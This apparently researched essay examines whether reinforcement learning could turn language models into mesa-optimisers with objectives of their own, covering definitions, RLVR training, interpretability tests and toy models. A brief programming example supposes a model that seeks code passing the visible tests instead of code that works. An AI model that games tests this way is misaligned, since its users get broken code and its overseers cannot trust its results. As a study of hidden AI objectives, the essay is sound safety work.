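# Could a Language Model Trained with Reinforcement Learning Become an Inner Optimiser Capable of Human-Like Reasoning?

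## What does the hypothesis say?

In AI safety research, mesa-optimisation means that one optimisation process produces a system that runs another. Training a neural network is a kind of search: an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the outputs score well. The trained network may have only a set of learned responses, but in principle it may also run its own search, comparing possible answers or plans against a goal. The hypothesis is that such an inner search could arise in language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents, if they are made larger and trained by reinforcement learning, in which outputs earn rewards, and that this search could support deep, human-like reasoning.

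Something like this view appears in both AI safety and machine-learning engineering. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, starts from an effect known as RL², in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning comes to run a further reinforcement-learning algorithm in its activations (the temporary values inside the network) while its weights stay fixed. The post argues that scaled-up systems of this sort will probably develop planning algorithms as well. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, an engineering paper, describes experiments that rewarded models for taking more intermediate steps. Backtracking, exploration of ideas and verification appeared in the output, and the paper suggests that the method might be enough for complex reasoning when scaled. Much of the difficulty in judging the hypothesis lies in connecting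 the post's claim about the algorithm inside a network with the paper's claim about behaviour.

### Optimised and optimising

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights, changing them slightly at each step in the direction that improves the score. A planning program that compares routes and picks the shortest is also an optimiser.

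A bottle cap is a product of optimisation but not an optimiser, because it keeps water in the bottle without running an algorithm. A designer did the searching earlier, by considering possible caps and choosing one that held. Hubinger and colleagues take the same view of ordinary image classifiers, which training has made more accurate but which generally do not search for anything when they label a photograph.

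When training produces an optimiser, there are two optimisers to distinguish. The base optimiser is the training process, usually gradient descent, and the mesa-optimiser is the trained network, which runs a search of its own. (*Mesa* is Greek for "below", as Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP, and serves as the opposite of *meta*.) Programmers choose the base objective, such as predicting the next word or getting sums right, but nobody chooses the mesa-objective, which is whatever the network's internal search scores options by. Training keeps the mesa-objective because searching by it happened to give good results on the training tasks. On other tasks, the two objectives may diverge. The mesa-optimiser is the network itself, described by the algorithm it runs, rather than a small agent inside it.

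The definition depends on a model's internal structure, so nobody can tell from outputs alone whether a model meets it. Hubinger said in the AXRP interview that he accepted this limitation because a network that searches and one that uses many heuristics can give the same answers throughout training, then behave quite differently in unfamiliar situations. Researchers still disagree about how strictly to read "search" and "explicitly represents".

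The usual example of a mesa-optimiser is a human being. Natural selection is the base optimiser, and its objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, or success at passing on genes through one's own offspring or those of relatives. Most of what it has produced resembles the bottle cap, which was optimised but does not itself optimise. Plants, for example, carry out heuristics that selection has tuned in advance. Human brains, though, search through plans in pursuit of goals, so people can do things with no precedent in evolutionary history, such as building computers. Their goals also differ from the base objective. Someone who decides against having children is competently optimising for something other than the spread of their genes.

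Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. They call it "evocative" and, to some extent, an existence proof. That seems about right. Evolution shows that blind selection on results has produced a general planner at least once, given an enormous amount of trial and error and a physical world to compete in. It does not show whether gradient descent on text and maths problems would do the same.

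The term "inner optimiser" is also ambiguous, as a commenter pointed out under *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post about a neuroscience paper on reinforcement learning. People may mean that the network's weights encode a search algorithm, or that the trained network goes on learning without any further gradient descent. The commenter thought the paper was close to worthless as evidence of search, and that continued learning was almost inevitable in any intelligent system trained this way. A network could have either learned search or a learned learning algorithm without the other. Learned search is a procedure, acquired in training, that generates several candidates, evaluates them and chooses among them. A learned learning algorithm, also acquired in training, lets a model improve from experience while its weights stay fixed.

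### How a language model is made and run

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the next token across a vast body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented every stage of this process for one family of models in *Olmo 3*. They produced base models by pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and question answering, and finally on long documents.

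Ettinger and colleagues turned their base model into one that reasons at length before answering by training it on examples with long worked reasoning, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally with reinforcement learning. But the boundary between base training and these later stages has blurred. They had already put some reasoning traces into the base model's training data, and in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture on current practice, Lambert (2026) doubts whether a "true base model" with minimal ability to reason in text still exists anywhere. So anyone who credits an ability to reinforcement learning must first show that the base model lacked it.

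The model passes the text so far through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. One run through the layers is called a forward pass, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so information can travel at most as many steps in one pass as the model has layers (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026). A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than that can't be completed in one pass.

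A model can get around this limit with chain of thought, the text it generates before its answer and takes back in as input as it continues. A result computed in the upper layers during one pass becomes a token, which enters the bottom layer in the next pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state", meaning a memory passed from one step of a computation to the next. An inner search could therefore run either within the activations of a single forward pass, where it would be short and hidden, or across thousands of tokens of chain of thought, with its intermediate results compressed into words.

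### One step of reinforcement learning

The most relevant form of reinforcement learning here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check determines the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes it in unusual detail. The Chinese company trained one model, R1-Zero, from a base model using only reinforcement learning, with no intermediate training on worked examples.

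Each training step used 32 questions, and the model generated 16 answers to each, 512 in all. A program checked whether the final answer was right for maths questions and whether the code passed a set of tests for programming problems. The model received a further reward for putting its reasoning between designated tags, but none for the content of that reasoning.

The method then scores each answer relative to the others for the same question, by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In an example from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), four answers with rewards 1, 0, 1 and 0 receive scores of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Rare successes count for more. If one answer in sixteen is correct, it scores about 3.9, and the fifteen failures score about −0.26 each. If all sixteen are right, or all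 wrong, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question in that step.

In the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert writes the core of the weight update that follows as the product of two quantities: the direction in weight space that makes a token more likely, and the score. The token becomes more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in an answer gets the same score, so training reinforces a mistake in a correct solution along with the useful steps, and discourages a good idea in a failed attempt. The method relies on these errors averaging out over a great many samples. Additional terms in the objective discourage the model from changing too much at once.

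R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer and included more checking and more alternative approaches.

This procedure includes a search, since it generates sixteen candidates, evaluates them, and favours the best. That search belongs to the base optimiser, and the checker is a separate program that is gone once training ends. The hypothesis is that the model might learn to do a similar search within a single answer, proposing options, judging them by some standard of its own, and keeping the better ones. It isn't obvious why reward would bring this about. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* points out that a step of thinking earns no reward and doesn't bring the outside world closer to a state that would earn one, so we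 need to explain why training on reward alone would favour it.

The "scaling" in the hypothesis is now ordinary practice. Lambert's lecture compares reinforcement learning with pretraining by GPU-hours, the processor time each used. For DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, reinforcement learning took about 5% as much time as pretraining. For Beam, in October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as much, and for Inkling 2 Small, a month later, an estimated four times as much. Much of that time goes on generating answers, so reinforcement learning's share of the actual arithmetic is smaller than its share of GPU-hours, but it is no longer a minor final step in training.

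### What would count as deep, human-like reasoning

"Human-like reasoning" is vague enough to fit almost any result, so here it means passing four tests of things that people can do.

The long-chain test requires solutions to new problems that take many steps, each depending on the one before. The problems must be new because a model can recite a familiar proof without working anything out. The relevant measure is serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another, so a thousand independent sums wouldn't qualify. *Ceiling of a Task* identifies problems for which no shallow computation can write a useful chain of thought, even approximately, because the tokens have to build on one another over a number of steps that grows with the size of the input.

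To pass the self-correction test, a model must check its own work, find real errors and fix them. In a well-known example, an intermediate version of R1-Zero stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote "Wait, wait", flagged an "aha moment", and went back over the problem step by step. DeepSeek-AI also reported a sudden rise in the word "wait" during training. The word alone is weak evidence of self-correction, because a model can learn to write it without rechecking its work.

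In the fast-learning test, a model must do well after a few trials in an unfamiliar environment, such as a game with unexplained rules. Hubinger and colleagues single out this ability when they explain how inner search helped humans, who can find good strategies in environments that evolution never prepared them for.

The new-concepts test is the most demanding. Steven Byrnes proposes a version of it in the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum. Researchers would train a language model on text from which everything related to linear algebra had been removed. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt, keep its weights fixed, and ask it hard questions that the books do not answer. This would test whether the model can learn concepts that make sense only in terms of one another, such as matrices, rank and eigenvectors,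 and then add to them. Speed doesn't matter, since a person with the same books would need weeks or months. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, though others in the discussion think success is plausible. Nobody there knew of anyone having run the experiment.

### Three claims in one

All four tests concern what a model does, whereas the definition of a mesa-optimiser concerns how it does it. A program that searches for the shortest way through a maze is an optimiser and would fail every one of them. A model might conceivably pass them all with nothing inside that deserves the name of search. So the hypothesis is best taken as three claims:

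1. The existence claim: training a language model, with reinforcement learning included, produces an inner optimiser.
2. The generality claim: that optimiser is general enough to meet the four tests.
3. The explanation claim: the inner optimiser, and not something else, is what makes models reason better.

The other two claims presuppose the existence claim, but they could be false even if it is true. Training might produce a narrow search that works for chess positions or rhyme schemes but is useless for an unfamiliar field of mathematics. Or a model might contain a somewhat broad search but get most of its improvement from knowledge absorbed in pretraining, from the extra computation that any long chain of thought allows, or from reinforcement learning making it produce more reliably what it could already produce occasionally.

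Mao and colleagues showed how far scores can rise for reasons of that last sort. They trained a partly finished OLMo-2 model with rewards set by coin flips, on prompts that kept the instruction to solve a maths problem but replaced the problem itself with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Nothing in the rewards or the prompts indicated what a correct solution looks like, so it is hard to attribute the gain to reinforcement learning building a new problem-solver. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence for both the explanation claim and the existence claim.

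Each claim needs different evidence. To show that the search exists, researchers would have to examine the network's internals and find candidates, an evaluation of them and a choice among them. The model's behaviour on unfamiliar problems is evidence about whether the search is general. The claim that the search explains the reasoning needs the most evidence, because researchers would have to locate the search, disable it, and find that the reasoning gets worse in the way the hypothesis predicts.

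## What would count as mesa-optimisation in a language model?

Some researchers treat mesa-optimisation as something to watch for in future systems, while others think every large language model since GPT-3 (2020) already does it. They largely agree about what the models can do, and much of their dispute is about how to define the term.

### From searching to steering

Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires internal search and an explicitly represented objective, is the strictest in common use. On the AXRP podcast, Hubinger explained that the definition requires search because a search picks from a large space of options, so its criterion greatly influences the result, and people need that criterion to be one they like. Hubinger and colleagues call this internal criterion the mesa-objective and distinguish it from the "behavioral objective", the goal an observer would infer from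 watching the system act. Only an optimiser has a mesa-objective, but even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. They concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that they are unsure whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent goals.

This is still roughly the textbook meaning, though *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that training on next-word prediction, like reinforcement learning, could produce a mesa-optimiser.

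Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, thinks the definition leaves out too much. *Selection vs Control* gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, which may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by formula, without comparing alternative flight paths. It hits its target even though it has no mesa-objective in the strict sense. A chess program also steers towards an outcome, but does so by examining many possible moves. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski applies this contrast to trained networks. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimisation algorithm, such as a planner. A mesa-controller is any network that steers effectively towards an objective, whether it searches or relies on thermostat-like rules and memorised tricks. Demski argues that a mesa-controller that doesn't search is as worrying as an equally effective mesa-searcher.

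Demski also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between search and other methods. Brute-force search tries every option, and heuristic search skips the unpromising ones. Newton's method, which solves equations by successive approximation, still goes through a series of guesses, but calculus can find the top of a known curve directly. Decision trees do even less computing, and a lookup table does almost none. Demski would count all of these. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, objected that "mesa-controller" then covers any highly competent policy (a rule for choosing actions). Demski accepted the point and proposed excluding systems that are "totally myopic", but admitted being unsure how to define that.

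Demski also considers an intermediate standard, under which the model must store its goal separately from its knowledge of the world and combine the two to decide what to do. The calculus method would meet this standard because it works from an explicit quantity to be maximised, even though it compares no candidates. The standard matters for safety because a network with a stored goal could misbehave in the same direction in many situations, whereas a bad habit learned in one situation gives little reason to expect a matching one elsewhere.

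People may not meet the strict definition, as *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues. Its author adds in the discussion that a person making a decision usually weighs no more than three or four alternatives, so the decision depends mostly on the heuristics that bring those few to mind. One reply imagines three prisoners. Alice thinks only of escape, Carol would leave only if she found a door open, and Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day but spends the remaining hour working on a way out. A prison architect would still need to plan for Bob as for Alice. The reply seems right, and by the same reasoning a language model that mostly recites and occasionally searches still contains a search.

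The loosest standard in use doesn't require search, only that the model has learned a learning algorithm. One contributor to a forum discussion called GPT-3 and all its successors mesa-optimisers "in a weak sense of the word" because GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to explore a tree of moves and relies on instincts shaped by years of exploring such trees. On this view, mesa-optimisation comes in degrees, with a little in GPT-2, more in GPT-3 and more again in GPT-4.

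### Two slot machines

A small example shows how much these standards differ. A trained network with fixed weights plays two slot machines that are new to it and receives the result of each play. The left machine pays out 30% of the time and the right one 70%. The network soon plays mostly the right machine. At least three different programs inside the network could produce this behaviour.

- The switcher stays with a machine that has just paid and changes after a loss. From the second play onwards it chooses the better machine 70% of the time and wins 58% of its plays, compared with 50% for choosing at random.
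- The counter keeps a tally of wins and losses for each machine, estimates how often each pays, and picks the higher estimate, with a bonus for a machine it has hardly tried.
- The planner imagines possible sequences of plays, works out the expected winnings of each, and makes the first play of the best sequence.

The planner's method is easiest to see with different machines. Suppose two plays remain, the left machine is known to pay half the time, and the right machine's payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Starting on the left gives one expected win over the two plays. Starting on the right also gives an even chance of winning the first play, but the planner can use the result to choose the second. If the right machine pays, its estimated payout rate rises to 2/3 and the planner should stay. If it doesn't, the planner can switch to the left. The expected total is 1/2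 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/2), or about 1.08 wins, so the planner tries the unfamiliar machine first.

The planner meets the strict definition. The counter is harder to classify. It compares two options by their estimated value, but if picking the larger of two numbers counts as search, then so does the last step of any network that picks its highest-scoring output. All three programs are mesa-controllers under Demski's original wording, because they all steer towards winnings. The counter and the planner also have learning algorithms, while the switcher barely has one, since it remembers only a single play.

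Nobody could tell the programs apart just from the shift to the better machine. With a well-chosen bonus, the counter would try the unfamiliar machine too.

Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, described inner reinforcement learning like that of RL² in networks trained on series of related tasks, and the forum post that reported this took it as a fairly clear example of mesa-optimisation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the work was close to worthless as evidence of search and replied that the result followed from basic theory. When an agent can't see everything that matters, such as which slot machine pays better, a good policy has to depend on what has happened so far. A network playing slot machines chooses based on which one has been paying, just as a network playing Pong moves the paddle based on where the ball is. Shah was content to call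 the result a learning algorithm.

Several people thought it mattered anyway. One pointed to work suggesting that such networks track the statistics an ideal gambler would need, which goes well beyond the switcher's rule. Demski argued that adaptation comes in degrees. A weather forecaster that has learned that rain tends to persist will predict more rain after one wet day. This looks like learning from a single example, but the forecaster only has a good model of the weather. If the pattern keeps changing, from long wet spells to strict alternation to two wet days and a dry one, the forecaster needs something closer to a general method of learning. Demski reasoned that a model that only recognises which familiar task it faces will stay close to what training covered, while one that learns as it goes has more room to pursue something else. After Shah's criticism, Demski considered the experiments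 only a small amount of evidence, but still expected more trouble with alignment than before.

Shah's argument about search is stronger, because the switcher and the counter adapt without planning anything. But Demski is concerned with how general the adaptation is, and slot machines are too simple to settle that. Shah's argument also applies to policies that training has already made good at such tasks, so it doesn't imply that a language model will adapt well here. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested language models, including GPT-4, which is now several generations old, on slot-machine problems. Without an explicit instruction to explore, models often settled early on the worse machine.

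### Where the search could run

A language model could run an optimisation process within a single forward pass, along a chain of thought, or over a long session as an agent with notes and tools. The candidates, evaluator and objective would differ in each case.

Within a forward pass, the candidates would be patterns of activation. A model about to write the second line of a couplet might represent two possible rhymes at once, with later layers strengthening one and suppressing the other. Those layers would be the evaluator, and the objective would be whatever they select for, perhaps a combination of sound and meaning that no programmer specified. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that a textbook search algorithm is unlikely to fit in a forward pass. Such algorithms repeat one operation many times, but each layer of a standard language model has its own weights and runs once per pass,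 so the network would have to store near-copies of the same procedure in many layers. The post predicts a jumble of heuristics with some search-like parts.

The probabilities a model gives for the next token are not themselves a search of this kind, although they resemble one in that every candidate gets a score and one scores highest. An image classifier also scores every label and returns the best, and Hubinger and colleagues do not generally count classifiers as optimisers.

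In a chain of thought, the candidates are attempts written in words or symbols. The evaluator is the same network, which processes an attempt in a later pass and generates an assessment of it. The objective is the standard used in that assessment, which may differ from the one in the user's question.

An agent session can last for hours and leave candidates behind as files. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) sets up a particularly explicit case, in which a language model with tools tries to improve a prompt, a program or a training configuration. The aim is to find

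$$z^* \in \arg\max_{z} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y}\,[r(x,Y)],$$

where *z* is the thing to be improved, *x* is a task, *Y* is the output that *z* leads to on that task, and *r* is the reward for it. In words, the agent looks for the version with the highest average reward. Each version it tries is a candidate, the scoring procedure is the evaluator, and the experimenters have written down the objective.

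The search belongs to whoever controls it. In most earlier systems of this kind, according to the paper, an outside controller decided what to try next and the language model only supplied local edits, so the search belonged to the controller's programmers. Here the model itself decides what to try, so it learned at least part of the search procedure in training. But its instructions supply the objective, and following them to maximise a score doesn't show that the model has a mesa-objective. How it behaves when raising the score conflicts with the evident purpose of the task might reveal its own standards.

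### Does a written search count?

A model asked to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each once, might write that 8 × 3 is 24 but leaves a 3 and an 8 unused, then that 8 + 8 + 3 + 3 is only 22, and finally that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) works. The written reasoning has everything the strict definition requires, namely several candidates, a test for each, a choice and a stated objective.

Whether the model is really searching depends first on whether the text it writes affects its answer. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* explains how it might not. In the post's example, a model is rewarded for approving or denying loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and denying Americans. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model wrote before a rewarded decision, so its chain of thought can keep passages that accompanied reward during training but now serve no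 purpose. Similarly, a model could recall the solution to the 24 puzzle at once but write two failed attempts first because worked solutions often include them.

Experimenters could test whether the model needs its written search by making it answer immediately, with no chain of thought. If it still gives 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), it didn't need the search. They could also alter the record, for example by deleting the note that 8 × 3 leaves two numbers over, and see whether the model tries 8 × 3 again. Changing a verdict from "wrong" to "right" is a less clear test, because a model that checks its work well may notice the error and keep searching.

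Whether a chain of thought counts also depends on what "the system" includes. Hubinger and colleagues require the objective to be represented within the system, and the weights alone contain no attempts at this particular puzzle. In one forum exchange, a participant suggested that a long chain of thought looks like a looping search algorithm, and the reply was that this is different from running an explicit optimisation algorithm inside one forward pass. That difference seems a poor reason to exclude chains of thought. Someone who solves a puzzle with pencil and paper is still searching, and Hubinger and colleagues say that being able to save and recall intermediate results should make mesa-optimisation easier. If the running system includes the text it has written, a chain of thought that passes the tests above is a learned search.

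A written chain of reasoning can show that a model searches, but the objective of that search is harder to establish. The user supplied the goal "make 24", while the model's own standard is whatever leads it to accept one attempt and reject another. In arithmetic, the user's goal and the model's standard are hard to tell apart. In programming, a model could be searching for code that works or for code that passes the visible tests, and its written reasoning might be much the same in either case.

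### Telling search from stored heuristics

Researchers can't test for a search hidden in the activations by tampering with text, so they need other evidence. The clearest criteria come from work on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. An earlier team had claimed that a network playing it was planning, because it generalised well and did better with extra computing steps before its first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) points out that the team never defined planning precisely. It defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes, perhaps only roughly, and selects the best.

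To look for evidence of a plan, researchers first train a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict the network's future actions from its current activations. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might compute the plan itself. But a network that had memorised a single good route would also pass this test. To show that the network is searching, the probe would have to find alternative plans that the network later rejects, along with some sign of how the network rates them.

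A probe can also pick up information that the network contains but never uses, so researchers intervene by changing the network's internal values and checking whether its behaviour changes. With two plays left, the slot-machine planner must represent the 2/3 payout rate it would expect after an imagined win on the right-hand machine. If an experimenter lowered that number to 1/2, starting on either machine would give one expected win, and the planner should lose its preference for the right. The experimenter would have changed only a prediction about one possible future, leaving the present situation the same. An experimenter could not do the same to the counter, because it doesn't represent payout rates after imagined plays.

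*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes interventions of this sort on a Sokoban agent. The researchers edited the agent's internal state to make it form and carry out a worse plan on levels that contained a shortcut. They also built levels to test whether an edit could make the agent play optimally where it otherwise wouldn't. The second test is more informative because almost any damage to a network can make it play worse.

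Gains from extra computation are, on their own, the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. More steps let a search consider more candidates, but they also let a model finish a long sum or refine its only idea. The pattern of the gains is more informative, because a search should benefit most where the first idea fails, more as the number of plausible options grows, and little where the first idea was already right.

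None of this guarantees a clear answer, particularly if *Clarifying mesa-optimization* is right that real networks mix fragments of search with learned shortcuts. A probe could then miss the search because there is no tidy list of candidates to find. The post does make testable predictions. It predicts that networks trained on the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit, will not rediscover the standard step-by-step solutions. It also predicts that a general-purpose model will use different internal circuits for chess and Go, although one search algorithm could handle both. Finding the same circuit comparing moves in both games would be good evidence of a search general enough to matter for the hypothesis.

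## Would reinforcement learning favour an inner optimiser?

Gradient descent will produce an inner optimiser only if having one improves the score and small changes to the weights can lead to one. Many arguments on both sides predate models that reason at length before answering, and some need adjusting for such models.

### Tuning in advance or searching on the spot

Hubinger and colleagues begin by distinguishing two ways a network can arrive at good behaviour. Training can give it well-tuned heuristics, or the network can search for a good answer to each problem when it runs. Simple rules give perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a search would add nothing. Chess and Go positions are too varied for tuned heuristics alone, and the best programs of the time combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search.

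Their toy model measures this work in bits. One bit of optimisation halves the set of policies still under consideration, so 20 bits pick out about one policy in a million. Suppose training supplies *P* bits in total and the environment contains *N* types of task, each needing a completely different policy. Building a network that can do *x* bits of searching on each task uses up *f*(*x*) of the training bits. The remaining *P* − *f*(*x*) bits go on tuning heuristics. Tuning for one task doesn't help with any other, so each task gets only 1/*N* of those bits. The search, by contrast, applies all *x* bits to whichever task comes up. The total for each task is therefore

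$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x,$$

and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this total largest, without spending more than *P*.

Suppose *P* = 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits of training, so that *f*(*x*) = 50*x*. Using all 1,000 bits for search then gives *x* = 20 and leaves none for tuning.

| Task types (*N*) | Bits per task with no search (*x* = 0) | Bits per task with only search (*x* = 20) |
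|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |

Each bit of search adds one bit to every task and takes away 50/*N* bits of tuning, so search gives a net gain when there are more than 50 types of task. This threshold doesn't depend on *P*. If each bit of search always takes away the same total amount of tuning, longer training doesn't make search more favourable. Search becomes more favourable only if there are more types of task or each bit of search takes away less tuning.

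Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable simplifications. The most important is the assumption that task types share nothing. Real tasks overlap a great deal, as algebra does with geometry and programming. If the 1,000 types in the example fell into ten families, and one set of heuristics served each family, *N* would in effect be 10 and tuning would come out ahead, with 100 bits against 20. They concede in a footnote that *N* is vague because an environment can be divided into tasks at several levels.

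The model also assumes that the amount of training needed to build a search doesn't depend on *N*, on the grounds that search is a general method that works the same way everywhere. This is hard to reconcile with tasks that share nothing. A search has to estimate which options would work, and that takes knowledge of the task. If the tasks had nothing in common, training would have to supply that knowledge separately for each one, so the amount of training needed to build a search would also rise with *N*. Finally, the model treats a bit of search as worth exactly as much as a bit of tuning, and it accounts for computing time only by assuming that *x* has some upper limit.

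The argument is strongest for tasks that share the same rules but differ in their details. For example, a search can use the same rules about walls and moves to evaluate a route through any maze, while a memorised route works for only one. The maths and programming problems used in RLVR are somewhat like this.

Experiments on small transformers, the type of network behind language models, support the idea that variety matters. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes networks that had to infer a hidden numerical rule from examples in the prompt. The number of rules in the training data varied, but the total amount of data stayed the same. The networks could handle new rules only if they had trained on a large enough number of them. With up to about 64 training rules, they behaved like an ideal predictor that assumes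 every problem uses one of those rules. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift across several kinds of task. The early experiments drew their rules evenly from all directions, but *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the shift also occurs when the training tasks have more structure, so it doesn't seem to depend on the tasks being unrelated.

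These networks acquired a learned learning algorithm, though, and nobody needed to suppose a search to explain it. The reason for the shift may also differ from the one in the toy model. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found that the parts of a small transformer that memorise and the parts that generalise are largely independent, and that a scaling law for memorisation determines how many tasks the network needs before it generalises. The shift therefore seems to depend more on which circuit learns faster than on how a fixed budget is divided between them.

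### Compression, people and look-ahead

Another argument for search is that it can specify complicated behaviour compactly. Listing every turn in a long maze takes many words, but instructions for finding a way through any maze are fairly short. Hubinger and colleagues reason that a training process with a strong enough bias towards short descriptions might produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze.

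*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, applies similar reasoning to text. A network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so memorising is easier at first. But text from the internet contains far too many sums to store, and with enough data the simplest accurate solution is to add. We can infer little about search in particular from this argument, because compression favours general methods, and some of these, such as addition, don't involve comparing alternatives.

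Training on human writing might favour search for a different reason. To predict the next move in the record of a chess game, it helps to work out what the player is trying to do and how they might do it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about other people's planning could use the same process to plan for itself. This is plausible, but a model can often predict what people will do without simulating their plans. For example, it can predict that a hungry character will go to the kitchen without comparing routes. Even if it simulates a character's planning, the objective belongs to the character and changes with the story. Reinforcement learning might strengthen the planning and direct it towards a more stable objective, though the argument doesn't show that it would.

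In 2020, soon after the release of GPT-3, AI safety researchers debated whether training a model to predict one word at a time already rewards thinking several words ahead. Suppose a line in a rhyming poem could end with "orange" or "marigold". "Orange" might fit the meaning better, but it is very hard to rhyme, so the poet probably avoided it. A model could detect this with beam search, extending several continuations at once and dropping the least plausible at each step. It would then lower its estimate for "orange" and predict real poems better. Training on each such poem would shift the weights slightly towards whatever computation improved the prediction. Chess problems printed with their solutions would have the same effect, and might encourage planning that the model could use on other tasks.

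One objection was that looking far ahead would gain a language model little, because it doesn't know who is writing or why. Weather forecasting has a similar limit, since even an excellent forecaster does little better than guessing beyond a certain range. The model could also handle the poem more simply, by learning that poets don't end lines with "orange", though that kind of heuristic is less help with a chess problem that requires a win in six moves. Others pointed out that a perfect next-word predictor couldn't benefit from look-ahead, because its probabilities would already reflect everything that might follow. This is true but only a weak objection, because a model in training is far from perfect and looking ahead may be one way for it to improve.

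On balance, it seems likely that a language model would learn to look a few words ahead, but the case for long-range planning is weak. Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for planning ahead because the reward depends on the whole answer, so an early choice matters for what it leads to. The model is also predicting its own continuation, which is much easier to foresee than text written by someone else.

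Reinforcement learning also creates an incentive for a model to learn during a task. In DeepSeek's method, the weights change only after the model has finished its answers. If the first page of a long solution shows that an approach fails, gradient descent can't use this until the answer is finished. Until then, the model can adjust only by taking account of what it has already written. More frequent updates would shorten the delay, but each would still come after the action it was based on.

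Botvinick thought learning of this kind was almost impossible to prevent as long as the system has a memory, reinforcement learning shapes how it uses that memory, and the training tasks are interrelated. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes him as saying of his own experiments, "You can't stop it." The toy model assumes the reverse of the last condition, but the condition makes sense because a network can learn how to learn only if something carries over from one task to the next. However, as with the slot machines, a model could learn in this way without searching.

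### Why training would reward a thought

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, a paper by Josiah Hanna and Nicholas Corrado presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, examines why a training method that rewards only answers would favour the thinking that comes before them. "Model-free" means that the method learns from rewards without using a model of the environment to predict the results of actions.

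The starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical description of reinforcement learning. An agent in a state *s* takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly less than 1, for every step of delay.

A thought MDP adds a thought state, τ, and a set of thought actions to an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). Thought actions earn no reward and change only τ, but the agent's policy depends on both τ and the environment state, *s*, so the agent may behave differently after a thought. In a language model, τ is the chain of thought so far, and *s* is the question plus any of its graded answer the model has already written.

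The first result is that the best possible policy in a thought MDP never thinks, which seems to rule thinking out. A policy that thinks *k* times before acting gets only γ^*k* times the value of taking the same action immediately. With γ = 0.9, thinking twice reduces the value by 19%.

Training, however, begins with a policy that is far from the best. At each improvement step, the method compares the options in a state on the assumption that the agent will afterwards carry on with its current policy. It chooses a thought leading from τ to τ′ if

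$$\gamma\, v(s,\tau') > q(s,\tau,a) \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where *v* is the value of being in a state and *q* is the value of taking a particular action there. Suppose the best immediate action is worth 0.3. A thought that leads to a state worth 0.6 is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so training will favour it. If the new state were worth only 0.32, the thought would be worth 0.288 and the agent would do better to act at once.

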